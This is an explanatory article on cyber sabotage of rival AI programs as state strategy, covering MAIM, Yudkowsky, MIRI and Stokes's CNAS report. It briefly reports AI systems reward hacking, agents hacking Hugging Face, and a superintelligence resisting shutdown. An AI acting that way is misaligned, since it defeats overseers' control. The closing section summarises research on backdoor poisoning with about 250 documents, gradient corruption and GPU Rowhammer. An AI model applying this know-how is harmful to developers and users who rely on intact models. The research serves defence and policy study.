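# Cyber sabotage of rival AI development programs as a state strategy

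## Why would a state sabotage a rival's AI program?

Cyber sabotage of rival AI programs is a state strategy of attacking another country's effort to build advanced AI, mainly through computer networks, to slow or stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, so no state would dare to try.

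Writers on the subject mostly have the United States and China in mind, with the United States ahead. Companies own the American frontier AI projects, which aim to build systems at or beyond the best now in existence, but foreign officials may still see these projects as part of a contest between governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to the success of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind. The analysts treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

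### What an attacker could reach

A frontier AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the code to run them. To produce the weights, a project's engineers load data and training code onto thousands of specialized chips. The chips pass the data through the model in batches, measure how wrong its outputs are, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error, and adjust the weights slightly. A training run repeats this cycle for weeks or months. The engineers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that they can restart from one after a failure.

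AI development depends on chips housed in data centers, which draw a great deal of electricity and need constant cooling. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, leading AI companies spend far more on computing than on researchers or data. The supply chain behind the chips is narrow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a large share of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

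An enemy could attack the data, code or weights, the chips and the buildings that house them, or the power and cooling. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND researcher Karl Mueller adds chip foundries and transmission lines to these targets, along with AI researchers and even investors, whom an attacker might threaten or kill.

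The mildest hostile act is espionage, which collects information about a project and leaves it running. Stealing model weights goes further because the thief gets the product itself, though the owner keeps a working copy. Whether theft counts as sabotage depends on the definition. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's critical essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a MAIM co-author wrote that stealing weights is arguably a "maiming attack", MAIM's term for any attack that disables or degrades a rival's project, because it shrinks the victim's lead.

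Covert sabotage is meant to go unnoticed or look like a fault. An intruder might tamper with a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Overt sabotage, such as disabling a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant, is recognizable as an attack, though the victim may still not know who did it. A kinetic attack physically destroys the site with missiles, drones or bombs.

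Any of these acts would be preventive rather than pre-emptive if a state used it to keep a rival from becoming too strong. A state attacks pre-emptively when it expects an imminent assault, and preventively when it thinks it is better to act now than later against a shift of power that may be years away. Pre-emptive war may be lawful, but merely preventive war, as Mueller notes, usually is not. Hendrycks and colleagues cite precedents from the early nuclear age: Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

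### Fear of success and fear of failure

A rival's AI project can look threatening whether it goes well or badly.

A successful AI program may yield superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. With it may come a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that other states, even nuclear-armed ones, could not resist the state that holds it. Patell and Guest add that the holder must be able to keep this position indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues call much the same thing a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its rivals, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks their critical infrastructure, while their nuclear deterrent still stood. A strategic monopoly would require breaking the deterrent as well. Hypothetical ways to do this include sensors that reveal where submarines are, AI that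 pinpoints every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defense good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike. The argument does not depend on any one of these, because a superintelligence would speed up military research in general and might produce a decisive weapon nobody has yet thought of.

If the project goes badly, its builders lose control of the system they have made. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behavior that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. Rendall and colleagues say that systems already knowingly break rules to get it. They cite, among other evidence, August 2026 reports by OpenAI and by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have good reason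 to resist being switched off, because it could not achieve that goal once it was off, and the consequences would reach beyond the country that built it. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

A government has less reason to fear a rival's success if it can copy the rival's model or trusts its own nuclear missiles to survive an attack. Neither helps against a system that has escaped everyone's control, but a government that takes that danger seriously has the same reason to distrust its own project.

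### How a lead of months could become a large gap

Rivals in AI may be only months apart, and a lead of a few months rarely decides the balance of power. The case for alarm depends on intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, all working around the clock. They do not assume that progress would speed up in proportion, but even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

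Suppose two countries advance at the same pace, one three months behind the other, and the leader starts a recursion that multiplies its pace by ten. When the follower reaches the same starting point three months later, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at its old pace. Even if the follower then starts an identical recursion, it stays that far behind in progress, although the lag in time is still three months. The MAIM author who replied to Wildeford and Delaney made this point without numbers, arguing that a small gap in time may become a large gap in capability, and that the gap in capability endangers a state. If the speed-up itself kept growing, the result would be what the literature calls an intelligence explosion.

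The calculation assumes that recursive self-improvement does not soon level off, and that progress in AI turns into power about as fast as it happens. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite reply that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that if an AI invented a superb drone swarm, someone would still have to build the factories, make many small decisions about them, and train an army to use the swarm. Expert opinion leans toward rapid progress but does not settle the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks.

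In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of the feedback loop in AI research were "arguably" already visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They cite PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark by Ben Rank and others, which tests whether AI agents can carry out post-training (the later tuning of a language model) on their own. Even extensive help with engineering falls short of intelligence recursion, which requires humans to drop out of the work altogether. Outsiders know about the laboratories' work largely from what the laboratories choose to report, so a rival government would want its spies to check.

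### Why a promise would not settle it

Even if the leading state truthfully says it does not want to dominate anyone, its rivals still face what political scientists call a commitment problem, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defines as the inability to make credible threats or promises. Abrupt shifts of power are a standard cause of such problems among great powers, because a state that makes a promise now will have other options once it is more powerful.

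Patell and Guest argue that a promise of restraint holds only if the state making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. A state that won a decisive strategic advantage through AI would have more to gain from breaking its promise, because it could take far more from its rivals, and less to lose, because they could no longer punish it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Rivals also learn little about a government's intentions from its promise, since an aggressive government could give the same assurances and bide its time. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

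A government's intentions can also change (a "type shift"). Even if they are benign now and its rivals know it, leaders get replaced, and power may change those who stay.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney finds it difficult to imagine anything that could bind a state in advance, with one possible exception. The United States could write into its AI's specification that the system must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any successor that lacks the same rule. He suspects that the United States would not accept such a tight constraint. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes a guarantee to share the benefits of superintelligence as very attractive compared with the risk of nuclear war, if anyone could make it credible.

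Patell and Guest observe that a rival is unlikely to be certain that an AI-enabled decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy other states. If a frightened government doubts any of these points, partial assurance might be enough to keep it from attacking.

### Would superintelligence bring dominance?

One good reason for that doubt is that AI capabilities may not jump suddenly. Wildeford and Delaney noted in April 2025 that the United States had led since 2022 while capabilities advanced at a manageable pace, with China about six months behind. But humans did the research in those years, and recursive self-improvement would magnify a six-month lag.

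Rivals may also keep up by copying each other's models. Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. Mueller suggests that Beijing might prefer to let the Americans develop the technology first and then make better use of it, in which case an attack on American laboratories would destroy what China hoped to take. But Delaney thinks China might not be able to compete even with the same model, because it would have fewer chips to run it on.

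Fearon presses the objection about nuclear weapons hardest. He argues that to escape the threat of retaliation, a state with superior AI would need either a first strike that disarms its enemy or a near-perfect defense. The first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would all have to work, and nobody could rehearse them. Meanwhile, the target would adapt, perhaps by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or smuggling warheads into the attacker's cities beforehand. Fearon points out that North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by vastly richer countries, despite its tiny economy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, likewise calls nuclear deterrence a key check on technologically powerful states.

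Pimpale (2026) disputes this in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a large enough lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without devastating retaliation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the question can be answered at present, because humans speculating about how a superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent could be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's reply to this sort of argument is that if we may credit AI with any power that physics allows, no policy offers protection, and the only rational course would be to destroy all AI work everywhere at once.

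Fearon has the stronger argument on invasion and outright conquest, because his opponents must assume capabilities that nobody can specify or test. But his argument doesn't address everything a state might fear from a rival's AI. He grants that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, and a country could keep all its warheads and still become a second-rank power. Delaney counts that decline as near-total disempowerment too. In this one analyst's judgment, there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

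A state's motive for sabotage depends on what its leaders expect from AI. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs matter more for stability than AI's actual pace or effects. Those beliefs could restrain a government as easily as provoke it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains a theoretical possibility, and Delaney notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to it.

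## Who has proposed sabotage or deterrence by sabotage, and on what terms?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known early call for force against AI data centers. He was responding in *TIME* magazine to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky argued that six months was far too short. He expected a superhuman AI made with anything like present methods to kill everyone, no matter who built it. He wanted governments to end large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for their own militaries.

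To enforce the ban Yudkowsky proposed, governments would track sales of AI chips and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. If a country outside the agreement assembled a large cluster of chips, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky did not propose nuclear strikes, but he thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to keep the ban in force. An attacker would gain no lead in AI, because the ban would apply to it too. Covert sabotage has little place in such a scheme, since governments would announce the rule and the penalty in advance.

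### The MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness that does not rely on a worldwide ban. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Deterrence takes the form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Nonproliferation means keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and military.

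Hendrycks and colleagues were arguing partly against a late 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission had proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that such a program would be hard to hide and that rivals would attack it, rather than do nothing, as the commission assumed, while the United States either gained lasting superiority or lost control of what it had built.

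Their escalation ladder starts with espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and where it is weak, and every later step depends on that knowledge. The next step is covert sabotage. Hackers can quietly degrade a training run, and planted or blackmailed insiders can tamper with weights, training data or the factories that make AI chips.

Secrecy limits how much damage an attacker can do, so a state that needs to do more may turn to overt cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants. If those fail too, some leaders may consider bombing the data centers because they think letting one actor risk dominating or destroying the world would be worse. Hendrycks and colleagues add that kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary. At the top of the escalation ladder, a government threatens things its rival values outside AI, or starts to climb the military escalation ladders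 that already exist between the two countries.

The steps run from hidden to visible and from bloodless to deadly, but later steps would not necessarily cause more delay. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, treat each further step as a signal to the rival that the attacker is growing more alarmed and is willing to go further.

### Already the default?

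Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the AI powers' situation. They argue that states have both the means and a motive for sabotage, because they fear that a rival will dominate them or lose control of its AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states have the means for sabotage. AI hardware worth billions of dollars sits in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, and they call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". Powerful states could also block the supply chains for the best AI chips for months or years, and a developer that tried to protect itself against all these threats would fall behind in the race. Governments would not need unusual foresight to prepare an attack, they add, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low.

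If that is right, a state that bids for dominance must expect someone to disable its project before completion. In the original paper, this requires no treaty, only that governments recognize their position. The hoped-for result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

This is an inference from motive and opportunity. Nobody has yet observed a government holding back an AI project for fear of sabotage. The inference would fail if rivals did not grasp the importance of superintelligence, could not see the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. A project's vulnerability also deters nobody unless the people in charge know about the danger and believe in it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they discuss what states must do to keep the arrangement working.

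### The upkeep

Hendrycks and colleagues model their proposal on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses. Each side feared that good enough defenses would let the other strike first and survive retaliation, so both chose to stay vulnerable. Under their proposal, AI powers would make a similar choice.

"Superintelligence Strategy" first calls for a clear escalation ladder. Each side's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, so that a government that finds an intruder in a data center does not mistake a limited act against an AI project for the start of a general war. This works only among governments that weigh consequences, which is one reason the paper proposes stopping chip smuggling to rogue regimes.

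Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that states should develop better cyber options. A government that has only missiles must either use them or do nothing. With more cyberattacks available, it could corrupt data or model weights, or disrupt power and cooling, without killing anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage that training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, because this gives an attacker cover.

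That advice is hard to reconcile with the call for clarity. A victim that mistakes an attack for a software bug learns nothing about the attacker's limits, though the attack may delay the project.

In case an attack turns kinetic, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. It also proposes that governments agree not to fortify these sites, because even a rumor of fortification could convince a rival that a bid for dominance was under way. Other writers dispute this advice because it would leave a state's most valuable technology exposed.

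The last group of measures concerns transparency. A state that can credibly threaten sabotage has leverage to demand inspections, which would help it tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs consumer chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. They also imagine AI inspectors that would read a project's code and commands on site but, to protect trade secrets, report only whether it was keeping to its declared limits. They admit this is speculative. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention location verification, which would confirm where AI chips are. In their view, MAIM can work in a minimal form without new treaties, but its more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

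### Prediction and recommendation

MAIM combines a prediction that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence with a recommendation that they preserve the conditions that make such sabotage possible and use them to deter one another. Delaney introduces the argument as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and will therefore use force against a rival's project.

A reader can accept the prediction that states will sabotage rival AI programs without accepting that deterrence by sabotage is desirable, or the reverse. Someone who expects sabotage may conclude that the leading state should fortify its data centers as fast as it can. Someone else may want fear of sabotage to restrain everyone but doubt that any government would carry out the threat.

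MAIM's proponents have changed how they use the name. In March 2025, it meant the situation that AI powers were already in. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling the existing situation "unstructured preemption" and using MAIM for the steadier arrangement their measures could turn it into.

This difference affects how Hendrycks and Khoja answer critics. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold warned that a sudden jump in a rival's capabilities could catch a state off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and sudden jumps raise the odds of conflict. But they say that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that the measures they propose would reduce them.

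This is a fair defense of the prediction, because bad intelligence would be dangerous even if nobody had invented the term, but it is a weaker defense of the recommendation. A government that followed the advice would build more cyber weapons for use against AI projects and say publicly that it considered their use legitimate. Either step could make attacks more likely. Inspections might more than offset that, but only if rivals agreed to them.

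### Pre-emption rather than retaliation

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. To deter an attack this way, a state needs weapons that would survive a first strike, and it needs to know who attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney objected that under MAIM, retaliation would be less reliable and the attacker harder to identify than under MAD.

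Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's project once it sees the project as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack, so MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They compare this to American action to stop Iran's nuclear program from producing a weapon. Attribution also matters less on this account, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible.

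Strategists would call most of MAIM's escalation ladder deterrence by denial, which means convincing a rival that an act will fail. Only the top of the ladder, where a state threatens its rival's other assets, clearly works by punishment, which means convincing the rival that the act will do it more harm than good.

Hendrycks and Khoja use the word "preemption" loosely. An attack on an unfinished project is usually called preventive, and the original paper used the term "preventive sabotage". The distinction matters because preemption is easier to defend legally. Hendrycks and Khoja have some basis for their term because they hold that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence may itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. They concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, but expect this to change as officials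 come to understand the stakes.

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an intelligence recursion, which they think would clearly warrant disruption. They do not insist on an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. But a red line can also be too vague to be useful, and they give "AGI" as an example.

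They want MAIM to forestall destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. They also think it would be useful against a rival that raced anyway. Such a rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and might choose less alarming methods to avoid attack. If it fortified its project and refused all talks, other states would at least know its intentions.

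### Sabotage as one scenario among several

In May 2025 MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky helped found, examined several paths the world might take. In its "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow AI development, much as they would under MAIM. MIRI also considered light regulation like today's, an American national project that seeks unilateral control over AI development worldwide, and "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the ability to shut down dangerous AI work and agree to stop it.

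MIRI judged that every path except the last seemed to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It thought a world of mutual sabotage might slow AI but was still too dangerous to settle for, and it wanted the American national security community to prepare for international agreements directly. Hendrycks and Khoja also want verified agreements, but they doubt that wary rivals would join a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations, and they see deterrence as the realistic way to reach such agreements.

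Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, reported in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025) "whispers in war colleges and military journals", and shouts from Silicon Valley, in favor of solving the AGI problem with physical strikes on data centers. He called this idea irresponsible and said it was taking hold in capitals around the world.

### Stokes's options and the headlines

Most of these discussions assumed that the United States was ahead. In *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published on August 27, 2026, Jacob Stokes asked what the country should do if it were not. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, now helps to run the Indo-Pacific program at CNAS, a Washington think tank.

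News sites presented it as a call for military strikes. The headline of a TechRadar article, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed that advice to him. *Съветник на Обама* ("Obama's Adviser"), on the Bulgarian site Dir.bg, said the United States should bomb Chinese data centers if it lost the AI race.

Stokes stipulates a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how competition between the United States and China would change. He makes no judgment about whether or when AGI will arrive, although TechRadar and Wilkins (2026), in the Futurism article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that he thinks it inevitable. He also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable.

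Stokes works through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it. A state that has fallen behind, which he calls the "laggard state", could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. He thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to Dir.bg, his reason is that governments already accept them to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war.

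Stokes describes kinetic attack as the final and most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. He writes that conventional weapons could destroy a data center, but Dir.bg also quotes him as saying that bombing would cross an important threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. TechRadar wrote that Stokes says the United States "should" attempt sabotage, while Wilkins, quoting the same passage, wrote that it "could".

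Of Stokes's nine recommendations, the one most directly related to attack is an exercise, built around imagined scenarios, to explore at what point and by what means Washington might step in to keep China from getting AGI. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and defends this by pointing to China's alleged theft of American intellectual property. He also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and a technically sophisticated way to track progress toward it.

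At an online event on September 3, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He wants the government to study strikes, including preventive ones, and to weigh the risk that they would lead to general war. The headline on Wilkins's article, which says he thinks it is time to "consider" strikes, is therefore accurate, unlike TechRadar's.

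Even so, a proposal to plan for an attack can alarm the target country. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, in *Military strikes on China's data centers* (2026), saw the report as a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had slipped into "fantasies of force". It called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism, though it acknowledged that Stokes had warned of escalation. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers because of how China might use them in the future. Dir.bg complained that Stokes does not consider China's probable response to bombing.

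Stokes's trigger, the arrival of AGI, is another weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja rejected AGI as a red line because the term is too vague to shape a rival's expectations, and Stokes acknowledges that its arrival might not be a distinct or observable event. His proposed tracking system partly addresses this, but the vagueness would still do more harm in a decision to strike than in an exercise, where officials could learn how much it matters before anyone gets hurt.

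### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who would act | Against what | Trigger | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | States that have joined a ban on large training runs | Data centers in countries outside the ban | A large chip cluster built in defiance of the ban | Prevent human extinction by stopping anyone from building superhuman AI |
| MAIM, 2025 | Any capable state that feels threatened | A rival's frontier AI project and, at the extreme, its other assets | A bid for dominance, above all an intelligence recursion | Deter the bid, or delay it until states can verify an agreement |
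| MIRI's sabotage scenario, 2025 | Rival countries | One another's AI development | AI progress that a rival finds threatening | Slow AI development; MIRI itself prefers an agreed halt |
| Stokes, 2026 | The United States, if China pulls ahead | Chinese AGI systems and data centers | China is close to AGI or has it | Find out in advance whether and how to stop China from getting there first |

The proposals have different implications if an American company hands its research over entirely to AI systems. Yudkowsky would have had the American government forbid the necessary training runs long before that point, and if it refused to join the ban, other countries could use force. Under MAIM, Washington should expect China to interfere, at first in secret. Stokes's exercise covers only what the United States might do to China, but his list of what a laggard state could do would fit China's position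 exactly. TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centers to protect itself. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, accepts that symmetry, at least for sabotage in general, and expects any state that makes a bid for dominance, including the United States, to become a target.

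## How could a cyber operation damage an AI project?

Researchers have tested two ways to damage an AI project, poisoning its training data and corrupting its calculations, but on models much smaller than today's best. Evidence about damage to a project's software, power or cooling comes mainly from accidents. An attacker can plant poisoned data on the open web, but the other methods require access to the systems of the project or its suppliers.

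### Poisoned training data

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, so an attacker can poison a model by publishing text there that teaches it to misbehave. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model, even that share is an enormous amount of text, so larger models seemed harder to poison.

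Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard dataset for each size had about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

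The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only with the trigger. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

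The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data for a different backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The same was true in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. There the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

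Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* concludes that a state could sabotage a rival through poisoning with few resources. The experiments don't fully support this, because the backdoors left the models' ordinary abilities almost intact. A state that wanted to slow a rival's progress would gain little from them. Souly and colleagues give no figure for how many documents it would take to make a model worse at everything, and the developer's routine tests would also detect such a general loss of ability.

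The largest model in the study was also small by frontier standards. The largest version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. The team did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages of a commercial model's training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so it may be one remedy. A developer could also filter its data more strictly and retrain from a checkpoint that predates the poison, if it knew which documents to remove.

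### A model its owner cannot trust

A backdoor could still hurt a project if the owner suspected it was there. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the testers do not know what triggers it. A government that planned to use a model in its armed forces, or to let it do AI research unsupervised, would want some assurance that the model had no backdoor.

If a government learned that a rival had been able to alter its AI project's training data for months, it could search the model for backdoors, but finding none would not prove much. It could repeat the training run with data it trusted, or keep the model away from sensitive work. In principle, a rival could create the same doubt by claiming to have planted a backdoor, though the government might think it was bluffing.

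This argument is about how officials would react, and the experiments support only parts of it. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive safety training as inconclusive. Evan Hubinger and others found in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they did not plant them in the first stage of training. Researchers also do not know whether a more ambitious backdoor, such as one that makes an AI agent act maliciously in a particular setting, would need more than a few hundred documents. An operation meant to create distrust also cannot stay completely secret, because the victim has to suspect something first.

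### Corrupted calculations

An attacker could corrupt the numbers that chips compute during training without changing the training data. Similar errors already occur by accident in what engineers call silent data corruption, when a faulty chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. The wrong result can enter the gradient, which the software uses to adjust each weight, and so corrupt the weights.

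For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because of such faults. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. Healthy servers always gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the faults.

In one experiment, the team copied the healthy server's weights to the faulty one after every step, to measure the error a single step could introduce. In the worst case, the error was 5.1 percent of the true gradient's size. When the team let errors build up, the weights on the faulty servers drifted from those on the healthy ones, but the training loss, the measure of prediction error that engineers watch during a run, looked almost the same.

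Drifting weights do not necessarily make a worse model. When the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Their answers differed no more than if the training examples had been in a different order. But on one server, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning for a reading comprehension test, and the resulting model scored zero, compared with 91 percent for the healthy server's model.

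Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, simulated defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for training, and collected more than 6,000 error patterns that the chip's own safeguards would miss. They then replayed these patterns in 7,664 complete training runs, on one of the 16 chips training a small language model of 124 million or 355 million parameters.

Depending on the setup, 57 to 76 percent of the runs produced a model whose perplexity was within 1 percent of normal. Faults that affected at most one training step in a hundred did no measurable harm by that standard, and damage began at about one step in twenty. In some runs the damage was obvious because the loss spiked or the run crashed. In others the loss settled slightly too high without triggering an alarm, or looked normal while the weights drifted. The models with normal-looking loss but drifting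 weights scored below normal on two language tests, so a normal loss curve doesn't rule out damage.

These experiments show that training can absorb many random errors from one machine. In a large cluster, the software averages gradients from many chips, which dilutes some of a single chip's mistakes. A saboteur could choose the errors and interfere with many machines at once, so the experiments may understate the danger from someone who controls the training software. But none of them shows that an attacker could make a frontier model worse by a chosen amount without anyone noticing.

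Developers can catch corruption by doing some of the calculations twice. Ma and colleagues found that a method based on checksums, which needs less computation, missed too many errors, and suggested using spare chips to repeat part of the work for comparison. Google used a similar check when it trained its Gemini models. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, 2026) describes a method that flagged suspicious weight updates and recomputed the latest step, which limited the harm in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports a method that kept training on course even when faults were frequent enough to ruin an unprotected run.

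All of these methods are designed for accidents, and an intruder who controlled the software that makes the comparison could switch it off. Checkpoints save corrupted weights as well as good ones, so a developer who discovers the corruption late has to find a checkpoint from before it began and repeat all the work since then.

### Faults forced on the chips

Computer memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electric charge. If a program reads certain rows of memory very rapidly, charge can leak from the neighboring rows until a bit there flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let a program change data it has no permission to touch.

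In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics processing unit (GPU). GPUs are the kind of chip that does most AI training. The researchers then aimed such flips at the weights of five image-recognition models. Flipping a bit that sets a weight's scale can make the weight vastly larger. A single flip of this kind cut the models' average accuracy from 71 percent to about 0.1 percent.

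Error correction was off in that experiment. NVIDIA recommends turning it on, which the team found slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that error correction does not fully protect the chip. With it off, the new attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the earlier attack. Error correction can repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory but can only detect two. With it on, the attack caused an unrepairable error on the A6000 about once an hour. Each such error disabled the GPU until someone reset it, which can take 20 minutes on a cloud system.

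These attacks fall far short of sabotaging a frontier training run. The GPUs they targeted use a different type of memory from the server chips in large clusters. *GPUHammer* found no flips on the A100, a server chip, and according to *GPUBreach* (2026), nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with the A100's type of memory. But NVIDIA said in a security notice that several generations of its chips, including recent ones, may be vulnerable. In addition, the image-recognition models had already been trained, so the experiment did not test what a flipped bit would do during training.

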